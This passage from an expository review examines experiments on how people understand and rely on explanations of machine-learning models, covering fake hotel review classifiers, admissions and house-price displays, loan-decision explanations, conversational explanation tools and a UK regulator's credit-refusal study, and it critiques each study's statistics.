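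For the flats, the constraint barely reduces accuracy. Dropping the number of rooms lowers the share of price variation explained from 37.8% to 36%, and nobody has to explain a negative weight to a seller. For the diabetes test, removing carbohydrate would give both patients with a reading of 130 a risk of 18%, which is badly wrong for each of them. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that a user can detect such cases by comparing errors on held-out data. Pazzani and Bay make a good case that lenders should care about signs, since they have to give rejected applicants reasons that make sense. A lender could still compare errors before choosing a constrained model. If that model is much less accurate, the lender would do better to keep the odd-looking weight and explain which feature it corrects.

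## Word weights and the detection of fake hotel reviews

Most of the formulas in the experiments described so far had eight weights or fewer. A linear model that classifies text has a weight for every word it knows, often thousands of them, which is too many for anyone to take in, so researchers show readers only the most influential words. In experiments on fake hotel reviews, seeing these words made people agree with the model more, even when it was wrong. It may also have taught them how to raise or lower the model's score, but it didn't teach them to predict how the model would classify a review.

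### Scoring a review word by word

The features are word counts, and the review's score is the usual weighted sum plus a constant. (Real classifiers usually rescale the counts first.) Suppose a positive score means "genuine" and a negative one means "fake", and a guest writes, "My room in Chicago was lovely, with a small bathroom." If four of these words have weights and the rest have a weight of zero, the score might be

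0.1 − 0.6 (my) − 0.9 (Chicago) + 0.4 (small) + 0.5 (bathroom) = −0.5

so the model calls the review fake. If the guest replaces "Chicago" with "town", which has a weight of zero, the score rises to 0.4 and the model calls the review genuine, although it describes the same stay.

These weights are invented, but their signs are realistic for the data used in the experiments. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues paid online workers a dollar each to write fake positive reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, and took genuine reviews of the same hotels from TripAdvisor. Three students each judged 160 of the reviews and were right 53% to 62% of the time. A linear support vector machine using single words was right 88% of the time. It sets its weights differently from logistic regression but adds them up in the same way. A later version of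 the dataset adds negative reviews, for a total of 800 fake and 800 genuine reviews.

According to *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), the word "Chicago" counts as evidence that a review is fake because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. Genuine reviews have more concrete details, such as the size of the bathroom. The weight would be unreliable for hotels in other cities, since a guest in New York might mention Chicago as a specific comparison.

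### Highlighted words and the model's prediction

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each worker judged 20 reviews with one of several kinds of help from a linear support vector machine, and 80 people received each kind. Some saw the ten words with the largest weights highlighted in blue, either in one shade or with darker shades for larger weights. The highlights didn't show whether a word suggested a genuine or a fake review, because that could have revealed the model's prediction.

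| What people saw with the review | Correct answers | Followed the model when it was right | Followed the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% | – | – |
| Two similar reviews, one fake and one genuine | 54.4% | – | – |
| Highlighted words, one shade | 55.9% | – | – |
| Highlighted words, shaded by weight | 57.6% | – | – |
| Prediction | 61.9% | 65.1% | 60.0% |
| Prediction and random highlighted words | 69.3% | 74.5% | 65.9% |
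| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% | 75.5% | 69.8% |
| Prediction and words shaded by weight | 72.5% | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% | 81.1% | 69.8% |

The model alone was right 87% of the time, so everyone would have done better to copy it.

Shaded words alone raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, and the prediction alone raised it by 10.8. Adding the shaded words to the prediction raised accuracy by another 10.6 points, but at most about 3 of those points came from highlighting the right words, because shading random words instead added 7.4.

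Adding the shaded words made people 14 points more likely to follow the model, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Because the model was usually right, following it more often was enough to raise overall accuracy, so the remaining gain doesn't show that people judged the predictions better either. On the reviews the model got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 40% to 26%.

Lai and Tan argue that the weights gave people useful information, since people followed the model more with real highlights than with random ones. But the real highlights raised agreement with wrong predictions by 8 points and with right ones by 5. This difference may be due to chance, since each group made only about 200 judgments of wrong predictions, but there is no sign that the weights helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. People can also accept irrelevant words as support for a prediction.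 In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments* (2022), participants often agreed with a prediction when the "top-weighted words" they were shown were random.

Statements about accuracy had a similar effect. Some participants read a false statement that the model was about 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss. They followed the model 74.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% among participants who read nothing about its accuracy. When the statement added that the model "is correct 5 out of 10 times", participants followed it 66.8% of the time.

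Lai, Liu and Tan's later experiments, with 480 people each, added a short training phase and showed the signs of the weights. People who had trained but had no help during the test were right about 60% of the time. Highlights without signs didn't significantly improve on this, but highlighting words in red for "fake" and green for "genuine" raised accuracy to about 70%. Adding the model's prediction made no further significant difference. Lai and colleagues see the coloured highlights as a way to help people while leaving the decision to them. However, anyone who sees seven red words and three green ones can guess the prediction, so the colours may have worked mainly by revealing it.

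The training taught people which words mattered but not why. In interviews, all 12 participants who had studied example reviews were confused about why particular words signalled a fake or genuine review, and some just memorised the words. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, address this problem by using language models to turn such words into descriptions of how fake reviews are written.

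A follow-up on the same kind of reviews, *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023), found less harm from highlights than Lai and Tan did. The 178 participants saw a linear model's predictions for 20 reviews, and 8 of the predictions were wrong. Highlighting the words that supported each prediction did not make people more likely to accept the wrong ones. Participants also had tips on spotting fakes and a warning that the model made mistakes, which may explain the difference.

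When participants also saw a second model's opposite prediction, with its own highlighted words, they accepted fewer wrong predictions and their accuracy didn't fall significantly. Reingold and colleagues suggest that this helps people calibrate their trust, but they had chosen only reviews on which the two models disagreed. Someone who became 15 percentage points less likely to follow the first model on every review, whether it was right or wrong, would lose only 3 points of accuracy, which is probably too little to detect with groups of about 45 people.

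### Editing a review to change the verdict

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people understood the model, whereas all the experiments above measured how well people judged reviews. For each review, participants first guessed whether the model would classify it as fake or genuine. They then had up to three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its original prediction. The confidence shown on the screen changed as they edited.

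Participants had to preserve the experience the review described. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but could not invent rude staff. Everyone had 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two practice ones. In some groups, highlights showed the influential words during practice, after the participant had guessed the verdict. Nobody saw explanations on the test reviews, so those reviews measured what people had learned. The study had 173 participants, about 25 per group, and took each of them 90 minutes.

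One model was a logistic regression on single words and the other was BERT, a neural language model. They were almost equally accurate, at 87.8% and 89.8%. The table shows how often people guessed the verdict, how far they lowered the model's confidence and how often they reversed its verdict.

| Model and explanation during practice | Correct guesses | Fall in confidence, practice (points) | Fall in confidence, test (points) | Verdicts reversed, test |
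|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression, its weights | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT, weights of a linear surrogate | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT, surrogate's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

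(Integrated gradients is another way to attribute a neural network's output to individual words.)

Seeing the logistic regression's weights didn't significantly improve people's guesses. While the weights were on the screen, they clearly helped people edit reviews to reverse the model's verdicts. People with weights reversed 36.7% of verdicts, compared with 8.2% for people without them. In the test, after the weights were removed, the advantage over people who had never seen them fell to about 3 points. The paper's text describes this gain as statistically significant at the 5% level, but its table marks it as significant only at the 10% level and gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 6.0. The evidence that people learned something lasting from the weights is therefore weak.

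The clearest improvement came with BERT. Arora and colleagues trained a linear surrogate that matched BERT's verdicts on 88% of about 13,700 extra reviews. One group saw the surrogate's weights as highlights, plus lists of the 20 words it associated most strongly with each verdict. In the test, this group lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 for people without explanations, and reversed more than twice as many verdicts, but was no better at guessing BERT's verdicts.

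These results don't establish that BERT is easier to learn to manipulate than logistic regression. Nobody who worked with the logistic regression got word lists, which seem to have made the biggest difference. Highlights only mark words that are already in a review, whereas a list also suggests words to add. About 18% of the insertions that people given the lists made in the test contained a listed word, even though they could no longer see the lists. Falls in confidence are also hard to compare between models, because the same change in score changes the probability less when a model starts out nearly certain.

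### Why people can push a score they can't predict

In a linear model, a word's effect on the score doesn't depend on the other words. Someone who knows only that "Chicago" has a weight of −0.9 can delete it from any review where it appears once and raise the score by 0.9. To predict whether the model will classify the review as fake, they need the sign of the total score, which depends on all the words.

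The fake reviews that Ott and colleagues collected averaged 116 words. Suppose a review has 100 words, and a reader remembers the constant and the weights of the four words in the invented example, which add up to −0.5. Suppose each of the other 96 words has a weight of 0.1, equally likely to be positive or negative. Their sum will typically be about 0.1 × √96, or roughly 1, in either direction, which is twice as large as the part the reader knows. If she guesses "fake" based on the four words, she will be right only about 70% of the time.

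The same reasoning explains how a surrogate's weights can help people manipulate BERT. The surrogate can suggest useful edits as long as it correctly shows whether a few words make BERT more or less likely to call a review fake. This holds even when its overall prediction is wrong, as it was for roughly one review in eight.

Participants who saw no explanations could also learn which words mattered by deleting a word and watching the model's confidence change. Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average, so the control groups had many chances to do this. The experiment therefore measured how much the highlights add to trial and error. They would probably add more for people who can't query the model.

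### Whether simulation is a fair test of understanding

Arora and colleagues argue that simulation is too hard after only a few examples, and that researchers can use editing to detect partial knowledge that simulation misses. Their simulation test was especially hard because participants always guessed before they saw the highlights and had to rely on memory. The reported accuracy also includes the practice reviews, so it counts guesses made before people had seen much of the model. A person who ignored the model and judged the reviews with 55% accuracy would match its predictions about 54% of the time, roughly the same as the logistic regression groups. In the apartment experiments, by contrast, people could look at the weights while guessing, which helped them when there were two weights but not when there were eight.

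Researchers still use simulation, but the tests differ in what people can see. Participants in *Editable XAI* (2026) edited rules and then predicted the output of a model trained with those rules. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) had people choose a label for a text using only the explanation. A high score on such a test may only mean that the explanation reveals the label, which is why Arora and colleagues hid the explanations in their test.

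Simulation is a fair test if people need to predict what a model will do. A moderator who wants to know which honest reviews a filter will delete has to make such predictions, and knowing a few influential words isn't enough. Editing is a better test for a guest whose honest review the filter has deleted, because he only needs to know what to change. People can do well on either test without noticing that the weight on "Chicago" comes from how the researchers collected the reviews. A spammer could learn to beat the model by leaving out the city's name without understanding why that works.

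People's impressions of a model they can correct are also unreliable. In a text experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), some participants could correct the list of words that a classifier treated as most relevant to a text's topic. The classifier's accuracy never changed, but participants thought it improved over time, whether or not they could correct the words.

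## Static, interactive and conversational displays

Most displays of weights are fixed tables or charts, so readers have to work out what the model would do with a different case. With an interactive display, people editing hotel reviews could change a word and see how the model's confidence changed. Several experiments have compared fixed displays with ones that people can adjust or question, or one kind of chart with another. Some displays clearly improved comprehension, but better comprehension had little to do with whether people trusted the model more or made better decisions.

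### An admissions model with adjustable inputs

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested 199 American online workers on a model that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The researchers invented 100 applicants with 15 features each to match a public university's published statistics, rated them by hand and fitted a linear regression.

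One group of participants saw only a list of the features, and the others saw one of four displays. Two displays let people change an applicant's features and see the new decision, and two let them scroll through a fixed set of applicants. One display of each type also showed how the model worked, using a coloured bar in which the features' contributions added up to the total, with the cut-offs between decisions marked.

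All participants then answered 12 comprehension questions, such as which decision the model would make or which of two changes would help an applicant more. For three questions, the researchers replaced the feature names with labels such as "Unnamed Attribute 1", so that participants had to use what they had learned about the model instead of assuming, for example, that higher grades help.

The table shows the average for each group. People rated their own understanding and their trust from 1 to 7.

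| Display | Correct answers (of 12) | Own rating of understanding | Trust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of features | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Fixed applicants, workings hidden | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Fixed applicants, workings shown | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable, workings hidden | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable, workings shown | 7.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 11.9 |

People who could adjust the inputs gave about 1.6 more correct answers than people who saw fixed applicants, and took about four minutes longer. Showing the model's workings added about 0.7 of a correct answer. The paper reports larger gains, two answers for adjustable inputs and one for visible workings, but people who saw only the list seem to have been counted in its regression as users of a fixed display with hidden workings, which lowers the baseline. The paper also says that all four displays clearly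 beat the list, but its own table shows that the gain from fixed applicants with hidden workings could easily be due to chance.

Some of the advantage of adjustable inputs may not come from learning. Cheng and colleagues describe the time they measured as time spent using the displays to answer the questions, so people may have been able to enter an applicant from the quiz and read off the decision. If so, the tool is still useful to an applicant who has access to it, but the quiz scores are weaker evidence of what people would remember without it.

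People's ratings of their own understanding didn't reliably match their scores. Showing the model's workings raised scores but not ratings, perhaps because a bar with 15 coloured pieces made people notice how complicated the model was. People with more technical literacy rated their understanding higher and trusted the model more, but didn't score better. Having a bachelor's degree was associated with higher scores but not higher ratings.

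Trust was nearly the same in all five groups. Some participants objected to automated admissions in general, including one who was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". Someone can understand a formula and still want a person to decide. Others distrusted the model because of the hidden feature names, which the researchers had added only to test comprehension. Participants didn't have to decide whom to admit, so we don't know whether those with better scores would have been better at spotting a bad decision.

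### Counting the parts of a chart

Cheng and colleagues' displays differed in what people could do with them. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) compared ways of drawing a model and tried to measure how much effort each drawing takes to read.

They compared linear models with generalised additive models, or GAMs, the kind with a curve for each feature that Rudin now recommends:

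prediction = constant + curve₁(feature₁) + curve₂(feature₂) + …

A linear model is a generalized additive model in which every curve is a straight line. Allowing other shapes means that readers get a page of line graphs instead of one short bar chart.

To estimate the mental load of such a page, Abdul and colleagues count the pieces into which a reader would divide it. They cut each curve at its peaks and troughs, because earlier research found that people take longer to read a line graph when its trend reverses. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has three sections. A straight line in its own graph counts as α sections, and a bar counts as β:

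load = sections of curves + α × straight-line graphs + β × bars

For a page with a two-section curve, a four-section curve and five bars, the load is 6 + 5β.

The researchers estimated α and β from the reading times of 305 people, each of whom memorised one of 27 versions of a house-price display. They fitted a regression to the logarithm of the reading time and got weights of 0.385 for each curve, −0.073 for each section of a curve, 0.071 for each straight-line graph and 0.049 for each bar.

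The weight of −0.073 means that, among displays with the same number of curves, people read those with more sections slightly faster, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The sign may have flipped, as it did for rooms in the flat-price example, because displays with more curves also had more sections. Abdul and colleagues combined the two weights to deal with this. A curve had about 3.4 sections on average, so each curve adds 0.385 − 3.4 × 0.073 = 0.137. If the logarithms are natural, a curve adds about 15% to the reading time, a straight-line graph 7% and a bar 5%.

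So a curve takes roughly as long to read as three bars. The experiment doesn't show that a wiggly curve takes longer than a smooth one, although that idea was the reason for counting sections. The idea is plausible, and *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) also starts from it, but it needs better evidence than these reading times.

(The published value of β also looks like a slip. The paper gives it as 0.686, which is about what a bar costs relative to a straight-line graph. Relative to a section of a curve, as the formula requires, it should be about 1.2. The load of the page in the example would then be 12 instead of 9.4.)

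### Bars are quick to read and hard to use

In the main experiment, Abdul and colleagues compared three displays of models that predict house prices in Boston. They showed a linear model with few features as bars whose lengths gave the weights, a full GAM as curves, and a hybrid that kept the most informative curves and drew the other features as bars. The researchers deliberately chose a hybrid that was about as accurate as the GAM and should be about as easy to read as the linear model, so the test favoured the hybrid.

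Participants studied a display until they felt ready to continue, then reproduced parts of it from memory. After that they saw the display again and answered questions like "If this factor changes from *a* to *b*, how much does the price change?"

People read the bars and the hybrid faster than the GAM and remembered them better. But they answered the questions about price changes most accurately with the GAM, followed by the hybrid and then the bars.

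That is surprising, because a linear model's weight is enough to answer such a question. Suppose the weight is −0.6 thousand dollars per unit and the factor falls from 20 to 12. The reader has to multiply −8 by −0.6 to get a rise of $4,800. With a curve, the reader finds the heights at 20 and 12 and subtracts. One participant complained that the multipliers left a lot of the maths to the reader, and another found it confusing that "increasing" a negative weight meant a bigger fall. Many people in the worksheet experiment with logistic regression also made mistakes in multiplying and adding. Among the economists, those who had only a plot judged individual outcomes best.

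Part of the difference may come from the scoring. The paper scores each answer by its distance from "the model" but doesn't make clear whether this is the model the participant saw. If all answers were compared with a single, more accurate model, people shown the linear model would lose points even if their arithmetic was perfect.

These participants were also unusually good at reading charts. Only 398 of the 1,858 people who started passed a test of chart reading, though the group sizes in the paper add up to 381. Abdul and colleagues conclude that most lay people aren't prepared well enough to interpret such explanations. Curves might be no better than bars for people who would fail the test.

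Participants rated mental effort at about 5.8 out of 7 for every display, so their ratings didn't reflect the differences in reading time. The paper's text contradicts itself about which display people found easiest to understand. The experiment didn't measure trust or decisions.

### Four explanations of a loan decision

Two studies from 2025 did measure decisions. Both used the same public dataset of loan applications, each described by 11 features, and both explained models made of many decision trees. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well people would understand a linear model, but they are relevant to reliance because attribution charts look the same for both kinds of model.

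In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, 288 online participants accepted or rejected eight applications after eight practice ones with feedback. One group had no AI. A second saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy of 83%. Four more groups saw all of this plus one kind of explanation:

- a SHAP chart of how much each feature counted for or against the prediction
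- the three most similar past applications
- an if-then rule that covered the application
- three counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the application that would have got the opposite prediction

The researchers had predicted that the SHAP chart would lead to the most accurate decisions, but its result (p = 0.035) didn't meet their strict threshold of 0.01. Counterfactuals came closest, at p = 0.015.

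An unplanned analysis suggests that counterfactuals helped people detect the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, they raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87, enough to increase a 20% chance of rejecting a wrong prediction to 37%. When the AI was right, they had almost no effect (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03). The abstract describes the benefit as more reliance on the AI when it was right. But that claim is based on the 0.84, which is the difference between the two effects and would be just as large if people had only become less willing to follow wrong predictions. The test had fewer than 50 people per group, and each person saw three wrong predictions, so someone should repeat it before designers act on the result.

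Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than the SHAP chart, but if the result holds up, only the counterfactuals helped them catch mistakes. A designer who chose the explanation that users said was clearer would pick the chart.

The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than any explanation. High confidence multiplied the odds that people agreed with the AI by about 3.4 and made the task feel easier. This was harmful when the AI was confidently wrong. In the worst case, 85% of the people who saw the AI's advice accepted an application they should have rejected. Across the eight applications, these people agreed with 69% of the AI's correct predictions and 77% of its wrong ones. They made the correct decision 52% of the time, although the AI was right on five of the eight. The researchers had chosen applications on which the AI was wrong more often than normal,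 so people would probably do better on ordinary applications.

### People who enjoy thinking

Reading an explanation takes effort, so people who enjoy thinking hard might get more out of it. Psychologists call this trait "need for cognition". The same study measured it with six statements, such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun", and split participants at the median score.

Among those who saw explanations, the two halves were almost equally accurate and found the task about equally difficult. Both ranked the application itself as most important to their decision, the explanation second, and the information about the AI last. The researchers had instead expected people with a low need for cognition to rely more on the AI's prediction and confidence than on the explanation.

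These rankings don't fit well with what people did. The AI's confidence strongly influenced their decisions, yet they ranked the information that included it last (though second when confidence was high). Asking people what persuaded them is therefore a poor way to find out which part of a display matters.

The result doesn't rule out an effect of personality. Splitting people at the median treats someone just above it as different from someone just below it, which makes a modest effect harder to detect. The researchers suggest that the trait no longer mattered because the task was so complicated. Earlier studies that found an effect used simpler tasks, such as choosing music or changing the ingredients of a meal.

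### A dashboard and a conversation

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju let people choose which explanations to look at. Each of the 306 participants judged ten applicants, first alone and then after seeing the AI's advice, which was right for seven of the ten. The explanations included a SHAP chart, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and a tool for trying different values.

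A control group saw only the advice. A second group opened the explanations from a dashboard with tabs, and the other three got them through a chat assistant. The basic assistant offered ready-made questions as buttons, another version steered people towards the features they had said mattered to them, and the third used the language model GPT-4 so that people could type any question.

| Display | Minutes | Correct decisions | Agreed with the AI | Switched to the AI's correct answer | Kept their own correct answer |
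|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 22 | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with buttons | 52 | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
| Chat steered by the person's reasons | 45 | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 62 | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

(The last two columns cover cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed and one of them was right.)

Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The resulting gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. People with the GPT-4 assistant spent almost three times as long as the control group, though some of that time may have been spent waiting for replies, and their accuracy was about the same. When they had the right answer and the AI didn't, they abandoned their answer about nine times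 out of ten.

The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker than the others because He and colleagues added that group as a follow-up outside their registered plan. But the control group kept correct answers far more often than every group with explanations, including those in the registered plan.

These participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. The apartment experiments suggest that this protects people against following a bad prediction, but it wasn't enough here. One difference is that most people can see that three bathrooms don't fit into a tiny apartment, while few know what makes a borrower reliable. People whose first answer is close to a guess have little reason to resist a detailed explanation.

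The planned tests found no significant difference between the dashboard and the button-based assistants on any measure of understanding or trust, so they don't support the abstract's claim that the chat assistant can bring better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. Compared with advice alone, the dashboard and these assistants raised only one of three trust scores, which measured how understandable and predictable the AI seemed. Ratings of the AI's reliability and of trust in general didn't change significantly, even though people followed its advice much more.

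He and colleagues also asked people which three features were most important to their decisions, and checked whether these were the ones that mattered most to the model. People with the GPT-4 assistant did worse on this than people with any other kind of explanation. The test measures understanding imperfectly, because someone who understands the model but disagrees with it will also score badly. Still, people who scored higher tended to make more correct decisions (a correlation of 0.33). How clear people found the explanations was not correlated with their accuracy (0.00), and those who found them clearer were less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong (−0.24).

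## Credit applicants shown which factors counted

Lenders in the United States and the European Union have to give refused applicants some explanation. In the US, Regulation B requires a lender to state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22 in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment, although her credit score was good, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that makes such assessments must describe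 the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, and the court suggests telling her how far different data would have changed the result. Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit adds a right to human review and a clear explanation when a lender assesses an applicant automatically, and member states have had to apply it since 20 November 2026.

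A printed list of weights would probably fail the court's test too, since most applicants couldn't work out from it what had happened to them. The court also wants explanations to help people challenge decisions, and applicants can object only to mistakes they have noticed. The loan experiments described so far had people act as loan officers. A British experiment put participants in the applicant's place and measured whether they objected to the decisions that warranted it.

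### Four explanations of the same refusals

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested 8,860 UK adults for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA regulates British lenders but has no specific rule that they must explain how AI judged an applicant. Participants imagined that they had applied for a credit card. They read a profile of themselves, which they had to treat as true, and then a message from the lender with its decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or answer "I don't know", and they earned money for each correct answer. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the lender's algorithm could make mistakes.

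The model was a decision tree, trained on real credit files to predict whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. Each participant saw one of four explanations for all five decisions:

- a list of all six facts available to the algorithm, with the average for past applicants and the source of each fact, and a note that the algorithm doesn't always consider all of them
- a table of only the features that the algorithm had used for this applicant, with labels for importance (such as "most important") and direction ("decreased your likelihood of approval")
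- the same table with averages and sources added
- the table with averages and sources, plus the exact decision rule

The explanations showed people which features counted, roughly in what order and in which direction, but gave no weights or other numbers for how much each one counted.

The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) prints every message. These are the main facts in the five scenarios:

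| Scenario | Debt collections | Late payments | Credit limit used | Income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 11% | £40,000 | Accepted, correctly |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 96% | £21,117 | Rejected, correctly |
| 3 | 0 (the lender has 1) | 0 | 11% | £40,000 | Rejected because of wrong data |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 11% | £180,000 | Rejected because of one feature |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 80% | £280,000 | Rejected without considering income |

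In scenario 3, people could find the mistake by comparing the lender's message with their profile. In scenarios 4 and 5, the algorithm had the right data and followed its rule, but the rule was bad. In scenario 4, for example, the tree rejected anyone with a debt collection, regardless of their other details. Participants had to decide for themselves that this was a bad way to treat someone who earned £180,000.

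### Better knowledge and worse judgment

The table shows how the four groups did. The group that saw the list of all data is the baseline, and the figures for the other three groups are differences from it in percentage points.

| | All data | Features used | Features, averages, sources | The same plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, all scenarios | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| 1: correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
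| 2: correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| 4: reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| 5: income not considered | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Knew which feature mattered most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| Had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |

The drop in overall accuracy comes entirely from scenarios 4 and 5. The explanations made no difference when the decision was correct, and two of them helped slightly when the data was wrong. The overall ranking therefore depends on how many errors of each kind the researchers chose to include. Compared with the full list, the table showing which features were used helped people catch about 2 more data errors per hundred but made them miss about 9 more faulty rules per hundred. Among wrongly refused applicants, data errors would have to be roughly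 four times as common as faulty rules for people to catch equally many errors with either explanation.

People who saw importance labels were much better at identifying the most important feature. This was not hard, because debt collections was labeled "most important" and the question asked which change would be most likely to get the application accepted. This knowledge helped little in Scenario 4, where the algorithm mistakenly gave debt collections too much importance. The people who were best at identifying debt collections as the most important feature were less likely to object.

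People's higher confidence is less at odds with their poorer judgment than Belton and colleagues' contrast suggests. The survey asked how confident people would feel to disagree with a decision "if you thought it was wrong", and someone can be quite ready to object to errors and still fail to notice them. The ratings of whether there was enough information are a better warning to lenders, because people who saw the decision rule were the most satisfied with the amount of information and the worst at judging decisions.

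Two other comprehension questions are hard to interpret. One asked how the lender made its decision, and the correct answer was that the algorithm compares applicants with similar people and flags risky ones for a person to review. Only 46% of the people shown the full list answered correctly, and the share was 12 percentage points lower among those shown the rule. The rule ended with the words "then Reject the application", so some of them may have believed that applications were rejected automatically.

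The other question was about the direction of a feature's effect. The main report says it was about debt collections, but the wording in the annex asks how annual income influences the algorithm. In every group, between 86% and 88% of people answered correctly. If they saw the income version, three of the four groups had an explanation that didn't mention income, so people in those groups must have answered from common sense.

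### Too much to read, or a reason to agree

Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons for their results and say that the experiment wasn't designed to test either. One is the salience of errors, as mistakes are harder to spot when there is more to read. The other is confirmatory information, where people who learn how the algorithm reached its decision may check whether it followed its own logic and forget to ask whether the logic makes sense.

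The number of entries in each table gives a rough test of the salience explanation. In scenarios 3 and 4, the list of all data had 18 entries, the table of features used had three, and the table with averages and sources had five. In scenario 3, people found the wrong data more often with the shorter tables, as the explanation predicts, but only by 2 points. The lender's mistake was visible in the full list too. In scenario 4, however, people shown the full list did best.

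So salience can't account for the failures to challenge a faulty rule. (Belton and colleagues cite the apartment experiments in support of it, although information overload was a doubtful explanation there as well.)

The full list may also have done so well simply because it repeated the applicant's income, the fact that made the refusal look wrong. Everybody could see the income in the profile, but only the full list included it in the lender's message, next to the average of £43,166 for past applicants. The losses of 6 to 15 points with the two tables that had no rule may therefore come from leaving out income rather than from adding importance and direction. The experiment can't separate these two effects because the researchers made both changes at once.

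Comparing explanations with and without the decision rule is cleaner, because the table above the rule stayed the same. The table below gives the share of correct judgments.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1: correct acceptance | 97% | 97% |
| 2: correct rejection | 93% | 93% |
| 3: wrong data | 95% | 93% |
| 4: reliance on one feature | 71% | 59% |
| 5: income not considered | 36% | 31% |

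The rule in scenario 4 was one short sentence that rejected anybody with more than 0.5 debt collections. The rule in scenario 5 was much longer, with four conditions and thresholds such as "greater than 78%". The short rule did more harm, even allowing for the low starting point in scenario 5. It multiplied the odds of a correct challenge by about 0.59, while the long rule multiplied them by about 0.79. If the amount of reading were the problem, the long rule should have done more harm.

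The confirmatory explanation fits this better. Anyone can check that 1 is more than 0.5, and people who do may feel they have verified the decision. It's harder to get that feeling from four conditions, and the odd thresholds may have made some people suspicious. But this is suggestive at best, because it rests on only two rules, which belonged to different applicants.

The small loss in scenario 3 doesn't fit the confirmatory explanation well. People who are checking whether the algorithm followed its rule should notice that their profile shows no debt collections. Perhaps they checked the rule against the lender's table, where the false figure appeared, and didn't go back to the profile. A better experiment would add the rule to the full list of data and give another group an equally long sentence that explains nothing.

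### What changes with a linear model

The tree used different features for different applicants, often only one or two. A linear credit score uses the same features for everyone, so if income is in the formula, every applicant's table of contributions has a row for it. An applicant with a very high income would see a large positive contribution there and might ask why it didn't outweigh the rest. The harm from leaving favourable facts out of the message should therefore be smaller than with the tree.

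The result for the decision rule is more likely to apply to a printed formula, because a formula is also a rule that people can check. The applicant in the earlier worked example can check the lender's arithmetic by confirming that her score comes to −5. But to challenge the decision, she would need to ask whether 15 points is a reasonable penalty for a missed payment, and she can't learn that from the arithmetic. Something similar happened with real weights in the apartment experiments, where people who could see the price per bathroom corrected an absurd valuation less than people who could not.

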